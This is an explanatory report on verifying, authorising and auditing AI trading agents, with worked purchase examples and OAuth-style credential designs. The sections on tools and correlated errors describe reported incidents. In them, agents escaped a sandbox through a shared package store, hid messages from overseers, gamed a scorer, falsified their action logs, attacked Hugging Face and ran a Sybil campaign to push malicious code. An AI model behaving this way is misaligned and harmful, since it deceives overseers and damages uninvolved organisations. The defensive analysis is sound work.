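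A buyer can ask for evidence that the supplier doesn't control, such as confirmation from the manufacturer that the serial numbers match new machines. It should not ask its own agent whether the sales agent sounds honest. If the sales agent's answer changes when the buyer's agent repeats a question later, that is also a warning sign. Repeated dealings may help a little, as average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% over the rounds of the game, but a firm that buys two servers once doesn't get that benefit.

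### Tools and their descriptions

An agent decides which tool to use by reading a description that the tool's provider wrote. If the buyer connects its agent to a shipping calculator, the calculator's description enters the model's input along with the buyer's instructions. A malicious provider can add harmful instructions to that description. The agent may follow them even while using another tool, and someone reviewing the calculator's code would find nothing wrong. The provider can also change the description after the buyer has approved it.

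Tools that bring their own code pose a more familiar danger, because they can carry malware. ClawHub is a public site for "skills", which are add-ons for the OpenClaw agent. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenSourceMalware counted 14 fake skills that appeared there within days. They posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected computers, and one reached the site's front page. *What–or whom–do you trust?*, by the data portability organisation DTI, mentions reports that 12–20% of skills on agent repositories are actively malicious. This range is hard to use because DTI does not name the reports, and the rate in one neglected repository might be very different from the rate among skills that firms install.

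The buyer can record a digital fingerprint of each tool's code and description when approving it, then check that the fingerprint still matches before each use. A mismatch means the earlier review no longer applies, though it doesn't prove an attack, because honest providers also update their tools. The buyer should also be wary if a shipping calculator requests the agent's spending limit, which it doesn't need.

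A firm can misjudge even a tool it runs itself. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access, but all of them could fetch software packages from the same internal store. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes what happened next, as does *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR and one of Redwood Research.

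The agents discovered they could leave messages for one another in the package store. They exploited flaws in it to reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had relied on the store to deliver packages and to help keep the agents off the internet. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the store was not designed to keep users from communicating. Agents also placed their own software in the store under a trusted name, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran it.

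### Agreement that adds little evidence

The buyer might have a second agent check the purchasing agent's reading of the server specification. Suppose that each misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both overlook the same error 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If both run on the same model, or both read the same misleading page, their misses will tend to coincide. For a miss rate p and a correlation ρ between the misses, the chance that both miss is

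p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss the same error 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, the covariance adds 5.4 percentage points, so both miss the same error 6.4% of the time. When one checker has missed an error, the other then misses it 64% of the time instead of 10%.

A much less careful checker can be more useful if it makes different mistakes. If the buyer replaces the second agent with an employee who misses 30% of errors, but whose misses are unrelated to the first agent's, the share of errors that both checkers miss falls to 3%. The correlation of 0.6 between the two agents' misses is only an assumption. The buyer can test it by planting known errors in trial orders and counting how many get past both agents. Of 200 planted errors, about two should get through if the misses are independent, and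 about 13 if the correlation is 0.6.

Discussion can make agents' errors more correlated. If several agents debate a specification and one argues persuasively for a wrong reading, the others may adopt it, and a unanimous vote then reflects one agent's influence. The operator can record every agent's answer before and after the debate. If all the changes are towards one agent's answer, the operator should examine that agent's argument and ignore the size of the majority.

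Many agents in the Hugging Face incident made the same error. Each had to retrieve a secret code as proof that it had broken into a target program, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the codes without breaking in. They did not simply submit these codes, because they had concluded from the published paper on the test that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any code obtained improperly. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not implemented that check, and the codes would have passed. Hundreds of agents worked on ways to get round the supposed check, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work. An outsider who asked all of them how the scorer worked would have heard the same wrong answer from many of them.

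### Agents that cooperate against outsiders

Collusion is cooperation at the expense of someone outside the group. Price-fixing is the standard commercial case, and pricing agents can do it without exchanging messages. Suppose two suppliers sell the same server, which costs them $8,000. Buyers will pay up to $10,000 and take 100 servers a month between the two suppliers. If both charge $10,000 and share the sales equally, each earns $100,000 a month. A supplier that slightly undercuts the other wins all the sales and earns almost $200,000 that month. If its rival responds the next month by permanently cutting its price to cost, neither earns any profit from then on. Keeping the price high is therefore better for a supplier that values each month's profit at least half as much as the previous month's.

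Software that changes prices every few minutes makes undercutting even less attractive, because the rival responds before many buyers have noticed the lower price. A marketplace operator could look for prices that stay up after costs fall and for price cuts that rivals match at once. Neither is conclusive, since competing sellers match each other's cuts too. A buyer sees only two similar quotes, which may look reassuring.

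The Hugging Face incident involved much more open cooperation. OpenAI had meant its agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues estimate that a single agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked ruining their own task to run experiments whose results might help the rest. Others recruited volunteers by putting pressure on agents that had little of their budget left.

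OpenAI believes this behaviour began in training. It had trained models to collaborate through an official tool, and in rare cases they also learned to use improvised channels, which the training then reinforced. All the agents came from one developer and faced the same test, and a way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. Agents from different suppliers have competing owners, so they may be less willing to make sacrifices for each other.

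The sign to look for is traffic between agents that have no task in common, especially through a service that isn't meant for messages. The messages can be hard to interpret. Wijk and colleagues initially thought "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing on the message board, referred to a project phase. They learned that it was an agent's name only on their third visit to OpenAI.

### A firm's own agents

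OpenAI's test was under singular governance, and the company had several warnings before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the package store as a message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI mentions no response |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to a cyber evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
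| 4–5 July | The store failed under heavy agent traffic, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access | Took the store offline, stopped giving new work a login that many agents had shared, and blocked the known flaws; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Stopped the evaluation and, on 20 July, found the link to Hugging Face |

The repairs in early July fixed specific vulnerabilities but did not address the agents' efforts to seek one another out. On 8 July, a day after the evaluations resumed, agents were again passing messages through folder names. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

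Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and some of those probably had no solution. Yet they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A long stretch of work without progress is therefore a useful warning in itself. If the engineering firm orders a kind of memory that nobody sells within the budget, it is safer for the purchasing agent to give up and report this than to keep searching for a way to finish.

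The two accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. This matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would stop agents looking for solutions but would do little to stop agents studying the scorer.

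Agents also tampered with the records of their actions. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%), Wijk and colleagues found tool calls that showed one command when the agent had run another. All the cases they noticed were small tests, but more careful tampering would have been harder to see. An operator who relies on an agent's own log needs a second record that the agent can't access, such as a network log.

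Neither account is fully independent. OpenAI was reporting on its own conduct. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they had six days on OpenAI's premises and accepted its limits on scope and its right to redact. They also relied on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the material, and could not query the main model involved. That model was an internal research prototype OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part. In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its commercial products could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore a better guide to how long a capable company can overlook such behaviour in agents it controls than to how often a customer's purchasing agent would behave this way.

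### People who never agreed to rely on the agents

OpenAI's agents harmed organisations that had no part in the test. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials for other parts of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. On the way, they used logins that Hugging Face's customers had accidentally exposed online. They also stored material in an account belonging to a user of another company, and took over an application that a customer was running on the cloud provider Modal. None of these parties had decided to trust the agents, and no marketplace rules covered them.

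They also could not count on a prompt warning. Hugging Face ended the attack on 13 July by cutting off the agents' access, and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not tell Hugging Face until 20 July that the attack had probably come from OpenAI's agents.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers a cybersecurity test of seven models over 122 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

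In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities, a small Sybil attack, to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left instructions where other people's AI coding tools might read them, and offers to collaborate for other agents working on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind, so in this case an agent's messages changed what other agents did.

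Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so they should not be counted as independent events. AISI had misconfigured some of the tasks so that they seemed to have no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI could not establish how far the agents, in their reasoning, treated the internet as real rather than as part of the exercise. It found no resulting harm and no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

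Its monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, because data was leaving through an anonymity network. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. By then the outsiders had protected themselves. A maintainer had refused the code, and a member of the public, suspicious of it, had opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI considers that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

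The engineering firm could be in the same position even if it never sends an agent to a marketplace. Its staff accept software updates and answer strangers' messages, and some of those strangers may now be agents. The firm can't inspect these agents or withdraw their permissions, but it can refuse code that no known person will vouch for and be wary when several new accounts all urge it to hurry.

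## Establishing who an agent is and what it may do

When an engineering firm's agent orders two servers, the supplier needs to know whose agent sent the order and whether the firm allowed it to spend that much. Authentication establishes who the sender is, and authorisation determines what the sender may do. A supplier may authenticate the agent correctly and still ship hardware that the firm never allowed it to buy.

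The easiest way to set up an agent is to give it an employee's login. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a common pattern. The agent can then do everything the employee can, and the records don't show which of the two placed an order. Another shortcut is to give the agent an API key, a string of characters that lets anyone who has it use a software service. The key doesn't show who is using it, and people often leave keys in configuration files and logs. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity, with narrow, short-lived credentials tied to whoever operates it.

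### One order, step by step

For the server purchase, the process could work like this:

1. The firm's purchasing manager signs in with a passkey, a cryptographic key stored on her phone or laptop. OpenID Connect, a widely used standard, lets the sign-in service tell the firm's other systems who she is.
2. The firm's authorisation server, which keeps the rules on who may do what, gives the purchasing agent a credential. It covers server hardware in one marketplace, up to $20,000, for one hour. The server follows OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets an application act for someone without learning their password.
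3. The agent negotiates a price of $18,400 and hands the order to a checkout agent, whose only job is to submit orders. For this, the purchasing agent obtains a narrower credential from the authorisation server. It covers one order of two servers from this supplier, up to $18,400, and lasts five minutes.
4. The checkout agent sends the order with the narrower credential and signs the message with its own key.
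5. The supplier checks that the signatures are genuine, that the order is within the credential's scope, that the credential has not expired and that the firm has not revoked it. If any check fails, the supplier refuses the order.

The signatures rely on a pair of keys: a private key, which the authorisation server keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes. The server uses the private key to compute a signature, a number that depends on every character of the credential. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the text, but producing a valid signature without the private key is not feasible. If the checkout agent changed $18,400 to $28,400, the check would fail. To rely on the check, the supplier needs a genuine copy of the firm's public key, which the marketplace could provide. A valid signature shows only that somebody used the private key, possibly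 after stealing it.

The checkout agent's own signature in step 4 protects against a different kind of theft. Many credentials are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. An OAuth extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a key, so a thief who copies the token from a log also needs the agent's private key to use it.

Agents can't tap a passkey, so the authorisation server needs another way to recognise them. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives a running program a short-lived identity after its host system has checked what the program is and where it is running. Ordinary OAuth permissions can be too broad for the credential in step 3, since they tend to cover whole activities, such as placing orders. With an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, a permission can specify the item, the supplier and the amount.

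Companies have used OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE for years with ordinary applications and cloud software. They could carry out most of these steps with existing standards, as long as both firms accept the same credential format.

### Passing authority from one agent to the next

Each handover should leave authority the same or reduce it. If the manager may spend L₁, her agent L₂ and the checkout agent L₃, the largest permissible order is

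min(L₁, L₂, L₃).

The same rule should apply when several people share an agent. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends that an agent working for one person carry that person's identity as well as its own, and do only what both are allowed to do. If a junior engineer with a $2,000 spending limit asks the purchasing agent for a server, the order can cost at most $2,000, even though the agent may spend $20,000 for the manager. A system that checked only the agent's limit would let the engineer spend ten times her own. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

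An agent can also exceed its authority without anyone trying to misuse it. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an office assistant that could file requests for access to company systems. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and a deadline was near, the assistant tried to grant the access itself instead of filing a request. A credential that permits only filing requests would block that attempt, whatever caused it.

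WorkOS, which sells identity software, notes that NIST treats it as an open question how authority should pass along longer chains, in which one agent starts a second, which then calls a third. If the supplier checks every link in the chain itself, it sees the purchasing agent's $20,000 limit and can use it in bargaining. If the firm's server issues a fresh credential for each handover, as in step 3, the supplier sees only the last credential and has to trust that the server applied the earlier limits correctly. When the agents belong to different firms, there may be no single server that holds all the limits. Engineers are developing a format called Transaction Tokens to carry this information along the chain.

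### When the limit changes during a negotiation

In the case Reid and colleagues describe, the buyer cuts its agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. Suppose that on Monday the agent looks up its limit and receives a credential valid until Friday. On Tuesday the manager corrects the limit in the firm's access system. On Wednesday the agent, which has not looked again, orders two servers for $18,400, which is $8,400 over its new limit. The supplier makes all its checks and finds nothing wrong.

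| Supplier's check | Result on Wednesday | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Passes | The firm did sign the credential on Monday |
| Scope | Passes | The limit in the signed credential is still $20,000 |
| Expiry | Passes | The credential is valid until Friday |
| Revocation | Passes | The manager changed the limit, but nobody cancelled the old credential |

If the firm had followed the steps above, the agent would have had to request a new credential for this order from the authorisation server on Wednesday. The server would have applied the $10,000 limit and refused, so the supplier would never have received the order. The firm could also set its systems to revoke old credentials whenever someone lowers a limit, but this helps only if suppliers check for revocation. OAuth lets a supplier check with the firm's server whether a credential is still active. This gives the most current answer,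 but orders stop whenever the server is down.

If an agent can place several orders against one spending limit, the server has to set money aside when it approves each order. Looking up the current limit each time is not enough, because two $9,000 orders would each pass a $10,000 check, although together they cost $18,000. If the server sets aside $9,000 for the first order, only $1,000 is left when the second request arrives. The server should check the limit and set the money aside in one operation. Otherwise, two copies of the agent could send requests at the same moment and both receive approval for the same money.

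Permissions can also go out of date because the agent changes. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, uses the term "identity drift" for cases where an agent gains abilities while its authorisation stays the same. A firm may have given its agent a $20,000 limit when the agent could only fill in order forms. If the vendor's next update lets the agent negotiate contracts, the firm should reconsider that limit. Kantara also warns about credentials that remain valid after a firm retires the agent that used them. Since nobody expects that agent to act, misuse of its credentials may go unnoticed for a long time.

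### What an agent can spend after revocation

Suppose the manager discovers that someone has hijacked her agent, and she revokes its credential. If suppliers check only the expiry time, the agent can go on buying until then. For r commitments a minute, each worth v dollars, and a credential with T minutes left, the firm's exposure is

E = r × v × T.

Six $500 commitments a minute total $3,000. In the worst case, the manager revokes the credential just after the agent receives it. The firm's exposure is then $180,000 for a 60-minute credential and $15,000 for a five-minute one. If she revokes it at a random point in its life, the average exposure is half as much. The authorisation server must also refuse to renew the credential, or the agent could collect a new one.

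A cumulative cap sets a separate limit. If $10,000 remains under the cap, the exposure is the smaller of E and $10,000.

| Time left on the credential | Exposure without a cap | Exposure with $10,000 left under a cap |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | $180,000 | $10,000 |
| 5 minutes | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 minute | $3,000 | $3,000 |

At $3,000 a minute, the agent reaches the $10,000 cap in 3 minutes and 20 seconds. If the cap holds, shortening the credential's lifetime from an hour to five minutes therefore doesn't reduce the worst-case loss, though it still limits what a thief can do with access that doesn't involve money, such as reading price lists.

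A cap on an agent's total spending works only if the authorisation server or the payment provider keeps a running total, because each supplier sees only its own orders. Forty suppliers could each accept a $500 order without any of them noticing that the agent had spent $20,000. The total should include commitments as well as payments. Otherwise, an agent that pays 25% deposits could commit the firm to $40,000 while paying only $10,000.

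Short lifetimes also have drawbacks. A five-minute credential needs 12 renewals an hour, or 12,000 an hour for a firm with 1,000 agents, and if the issuing server fails, every agent stops within five minutes. Firms sometimes ease this by giving the agent a refresh token, a second credential that it can exchange for new ones. Thakker argues that a refresh token stored beside a short-lived credential is in effect a long-lived secret. A proxy, a separate program that holds the credentials and attaches them to the agent's requests, is safer. But it needs its own list of permitted destinations, because otherwise it will attach credentials to any request a hijacked agent makes.

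### Designs for agent identity

The steps so far assume that the supplier can recognise the buyer's agent. Chan and colleagues propose three kinds of infrastructure for this. Identity binding authenticates a person or company and then links that identity to an agent or its actions. Certification provides claims about an agent that others can verify, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID would hold this information for a single agent instance, meaning one running copy with its own user, history and tools, because two copies of the same software can behave differently. Their paper is a research agenda, so it doesn't test any of the three.

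Nguyen and Husain's *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes South and colleagues' *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) as a proposal to extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect so that a user can give an agent limited, revocable authority with a clear chain of accountability. Delegation proposals of this type use signed tokens with a scope and an expiry time.

NIST is trying to turn such ideas into guidance that firms can follow. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a demonstration project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* and asked for comments. NIST received about 650 emailed responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. More respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to replace them.

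On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved as the stakes rise. Its actions should go into a record that it can't alter. The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. A sales agent might persuade the purchasing agent's model to attempt a $30,000 order, but the authorisation server would refuse it, because the server is ordinary software that compares the order's price with the spending limit.

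The tenets are guidance, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet them. It plans to build demonstrations with commercially available products and publish a practice guide. Some software for agent identity is already available. Cisco, for example, has announced the first release of AGNTCY Agent Identity, which assigns, verifies and manages agents' credentials, though this doesn't mean it is widely used.

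### A test of federated identity and attestation

Agent Trust Infrastructure goes further than the other designs in that Nguyen and Husain built it and attacked it. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority, which signs certificates for its agents, and partner organisations exchange their authorities' public keys. The receiving organisation accepts a certificate only if a partner signed it for one of that partner's own agents. There is no central authority, so someone who steals one organisation's signing key can forge identities only for that organisation's agents.

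The design adds attestation, which is evidence of what is running behind an identity. The software compares an agent's model, its tools and a digital fingerprint of its standing instructions with approved versions. This would show whether the vendor had changed the sales agent's model.

Nguyen and Husain simulated a federation of eight organisations and ran 14 kinds of attack. They planned 75 trials of each attack, using five AI models, five wordings and three repetitions. Overall, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% without the defences to 84% with all of them, but for three of the attacks they inferred part of the results from how the checks work. For the 11 attacks they ran at every stage, the share rose from 40% to 80%.

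The average is less informative than the individual results because it depends on which attacks were tested. Outsiders without a key succeeded in 80% of attempts before the agents had identities, and never afterwards. Attestation stopped every attempt to secretly replace an agent's model, and no attempt was stopped without it. But the defences made almost no difference to prompt injection, which failed in 52% of attempts with them and 51% without. A supplier that checks every certificate perfectly can therefore still receive an order that comes from the right agent and is within that agent's limits, but was caused by a stranger's web page.

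The simulation was also an easier test than a real federation. All eight organisations ran in one computer process, and the attack trials involved only two of them. The software checked identity and attestation when a request first arrived, but not for agents the request reached later, which leaves some room for the stale-permission problem. The released package lets a receiving organisation check a signed report of what the caller's agent is running, but no such report passed between organisations in the simulation that produced the attack results. The agent's own host computer produces the report, so a dishonest host can falsify it. Special hardware could make that harder, but Nguyen and Husain have not built that part.

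The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, among them GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. This matters little for checks that run in ordinary code, but more for attacks that succeed only if the model complies, since one model refused prompt injection 93% of the time and two others never refused it. The checks took about 174 microseconds per request, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

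### Recording a buyer's consent to pay

Payments involve banks and card networks, which also need to know what the buyer agreed to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records consent in signed mandates. In the version published in September 2025, a buyer who is present signs a cart mandate, which lists the exact items and the price. A buyer who will be away signs an intent mandate in advance, which sets conditions such as product type, a price limit and an expiry date. The agent may then buy what meets those conditions. The network and the bank receive a separate payment mandate, which records that an agent took part.

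A cart mandate lets the purchasing manager notice that the price excludes tax or that the memory figure is the total for both servers. With an intent mandate, she depends on her own wording, and an agent that misreads an ambiguous phrase could buy the wrong servers and still be within the mandate.

Mastercard and Visa both replace the card number with a token, a substitute number whose use the network can restrict. Mastercard's Agent Pay ties the token to an agent that the cardholder has approved. Visa's Intelligent Commerce lets the cardholder set spending limits and conditions, which Visa can compare with the agent's payment request. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, agents sign their web requests so that a merchant can tell an approved agent from other automated traffic. Anyone with the right public keys can check an AP2 mandate, whereas a merchant has to rely on the network to apply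 the limits on a card token. However, the network sees every payment made with the token, so it can keep the running total needed to enforce a cumulative spending cap. Each scheme's rules determine who bears the loss on a disputed payment.

These records are worthless if the agent can press the "approve" button itself. The article on the office assistant suggests that risky requests should require something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap, and that the record should contain exactly what the person saw. In its example, each approval covers one request and expires if unused. If the connection fails and the agent resends the request, the system returns the original receipt instead of creating a second request, which could prevent a firm that buys servers from placing a duplicate $18,400 order.

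Asking for approval more often doesn't necessarily make an agent safer. If an agent makes six purchases a minute, the manager has ten seconds to review each one, and she would soon approve them without reading. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to attacks in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person accepts one. It seems better to rely on the cap for routine purchases and ask the manager to approve only large or unusual ones.

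### Identifying the agent, the firm or the person

The supplier could ask for the identity of the agent, the firm that deployed it, or the person it is working for, and each is useful for a different purpose.

| Identity | What the supplier can do with it | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Connect the order with tests and earlier orders, and block one faulty agent | Who will pay, and whether a new copy will behave the same way |
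| Deployer | Send an invoice and enforce a contract | Which agent acted, and for whom |
| Human principal | Check that person's authority and ask what they wanted | Whether the person saw this particular order |

For the server purchase, the supplier cares most about who deployed the agent, because that firm will pay. The firm also needs to know which agent placed the order. If all its agents share one credential, its records can't show which of them ordered the wrong memory. Thakker advises choosing an agent's identity by the kind of work it does. An agent that restocks standard parts is doing a job for the business and should act under its own identity alone. An agent that buys servers for one engineer should carry the engineer's identity too. Her name can stay in the firm's records, because the supplier needs only proof that the firm authorised the order.

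Spruce Systems (2026), a digital identity company, suggested in its comments to NIST that an agent keep a lasting identity for audits and receive separate permissions that expire when the task ends. The supplier could then recognise the agent on a later task without having to accept the spending limit from an earlier one.

Consumers' agents are harder to identify. A shop has little or no control over how a customer sets up an agent, and if the customer has given the agent a password, the shop may not realise that it is dealing with software. The FIDO Alliance, which develops passkey standards, is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST describes this work as at an early stage. Until such credentials exist, a shop can identify little more than the customer's account.

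### Privacy, small suppliers and lock-in

Tying every agent to a named person or firm makes it easier to hold someone responsible for misconduct, but also creates a record of who deals with whom. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that their certificates and logs could expose relationships between organisations. If the engineering firm's agent uses the same identifier everywhere, suppliers can combine their records to work out what the firm is building.

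Chan and colleagues reply that linking an identity to an agent doesn't require publishing it. An intermediary could hold the name and release it only to authorised parties, for example in a legal dispute, or confirm only that a real person is responsible. OpenID Connect also allows a different identifier for each recipient, which would make it harder for suppliers to match their records. But the intermediary becomes a tempting target for thieves, and separate identifiers also make it harder for an honest buyer to show a new supplier its record with others. For an order of servers, a reasonable compromise is to show the supplier the firm's name and keep employees' names inside the firm.

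Identity requirements can also keep small firms out. If vetting and certificates cost a supplier $1,200 a year, that comes to $1.20 a sale with 1,000 sales, but $120 with ten. Direct agreements add to the burden because every pair of organisations must exchange keys, so n organisations need n(n − 1)/2 exchanges. Eight organisations need 28, while 1,000 would need 499,500. A small supplier can't manage its 999 exchanges, but if a marketplace distributed everyone's keys, each organisation would only have to register once.

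The cost of credentials may fall. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, has issued free certificates to websites since 2015 by automating the check that an applicant controls a web address. But controlling an address doesn't prove that a company exists or has servers to sell, and checking these things still takes work. Buyers can help reduce the cost by asking for fewer credentials from an unknown supplier that accepts payment on delivery.

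A supplier can become locked in to the vendor of its sales agent. If the vendor holds the agent's private key and issues its identity, a supplier that changes vendors has to start again with a new identity and no history. Open standards help only partly, because another vendor may be able to read the old credential but can't sign with a key it doesn't have. In Nguyen and Husain's design, the agent's identifier is a fingerprint of its public key, so replacing the key also changes the identifier. Their system doesn't include key replacement.

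The supplier can avoid most of this by keeping the main identity under its own web address and key, and giving the vendor a credential that the supplier can revoke. When it changes vendors, it cancels that credential and issues another, and buyers still deal with the same supplier. A small firm may not want to look after keys, and if it loses them it could be worse off than if it had depended on a vendor. Such a firm could ask a bank or the marketplace to hold the keys, provided the contract lets it take the identity elsewhere.

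## Testing, auditing and certifying agents and their operators

Once the buyer knows whose sales agent it is dealing with, it can ask for evidence that the agent works. Testers can examine the agent's behaviour, the controls of the organisation that deployed it, or the combined system the agent will operate in.

| What to check | How, for the server purchase | What could still go wrong after a pass |
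|---|---|---|
| The sales agent's behaviour | Send it several hundred trial enquiries and compare its answers with the supplier's stock list | The vendor changes the agent, or a buyer's agent behaves unlike the trial enquiries |
| The supplier's controls | Inspect who can change the agent's instructions, who handles complaints and how fast staff can stop it | Staff follow every procedure, but the agent misreads memory specifications |
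| The combined system | Run both agents through complete purchases on a copy of the marketplace | Live trading produces a case that nobody thought to include |

One good demonstration is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently over repeated trials, which is often what matters. If a sales agent answers n independent enquiries without a mistake, the tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below roughly 3/n, or about 1% after 300 enquiries. This limit applies only to enquiries like those in the test.

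### Why two sound agents can fail together

In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two booksellers on Amazon asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies, and he explains why in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. One seller's software regularly set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other seller's software charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price, perhaps because that seller had no copy and planned to buy one from its rival if an order came in. Each round of changes multiplied the price by about 1.27.

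Either program would have passed a test against a rival with a fixed price. If the two multipliers are a and b, the price after n rounds is the starting price times (ab)ⁿ, which grows without limit when ab is above 1. A seller that knows only its own multiplier can't tell whether that will happen.

Agents that negotiate in ordinary language can produce the same effect in less obvious ways. Suppose the purchasing agent accepts a substitute server if it is at most 10% slower than the one last offered, and the sales agent suggests a substitute whenever a model is out of stock. Both rules look reasonable, but three substitutions, each within the limit, could leave the buyer with a server 27% slower than the one it wanted (1 − 0.9³).

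Reid and colleagues recommend controls that depend on filling gaps in current methods. One gap they name is multi-agent evaluation, which would look for failures of this kind.

### Testing agents in the same environment

The obvious remedy is to run the agents together before they trade for real. The marketplace operator is well placed to organise this:

1. It sets up a copy of the marketplace with test money and no route to the internet.
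2. The buyer and the vendor load the versions, instructions and tools that they will use in live trading.
3. The operator runs the purchase many times and varies the conditions, for example with late replies, missing stock, a spending limit that falls halfway through or an instruction hidden in a product page.
4. It scores each run from the marketplace's records of what the agents ordered, paid and disclosed, because an agent's own account may be wrong.
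5. It repeats the runs when either side changes its agent.

In AISI's July 2026 test, agents with internet access acted against outsiders, which is a good reason for the isolation in step 1. The vendor may also refuse to show customers its agent's instructions. If the operator hosts both agents and returns only the results, neither side sees the other's instructions, though both must trust the operator with their own.

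Testing every pair of agents soon becomes expensive. A marketplace with 200 kinds of buying agent and 50 kinds of selling agent has 10,000 pairs. At 300 runs a pair, the operator needs 3 million runs, and a change to one selling agent requires another 60,000. Even then, the 300 runs for a pair have a 74% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 1,000 purchases (0.999³⁰⁰).

Testing each agent against simulated counterparties takes less work. Twenty simulated buyers would reduce the test runs for a new sales agent from 60,000 to 6,000. They can also play attackers, which real customers would not volunteer to do. But they behave only in ways their designers thought of, and they should not run on the sales agent's own model.

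Tests with two agents also miss problems that arise only among many. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of messages among about 1,200 agents, and a test of any two of them would probably have revealed little. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Operators can partly avoid this by placing small live orders without warning, much as retailers send mystery shoppers.

### How a third-party audit works

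If the supplier or its vendor runs the tests, the buyer still depends on the parties it wants to check. An outside auditor can help, but the parties first have to agree on what the auditor will examine. "The sales agent" might mean the vendor's product with its standard settings, or the supplier's copy with the supplier's prices, tools and warranty terms. An audit of the standard product would not cover a warranty instruction that the supplier added later.

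Access determines how much the auditor can find. An auditor who can only send messages can estimate how often the agent makes mistakes, but may miss a rare, dangerous one. With the agent's instructions, logs and list of tools, the auditor can work out where the agent is likely to fail and test those cases directly. Interviews and internal records can show whether staff really stop the agent when complaints arrive. The supplier can't hand over what only the vendor holds, so its contract with the vendor has to provide for audits. An auditor who uses an AI model to grade thousands of transcripts should also have people recheck a sample, since the grader may miss the same mistakes the agent does.

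California's new law on AI auditors, CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires an audit report to describe the scope, the results and the evidence for them, and to suggest remedies for deficiencies where appropriate. The report must also describe the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access. A buyer should probably read the limitations first, but will have to ask the supplier for the report, because the law requires the auditor to give it only to the organisation it audited.

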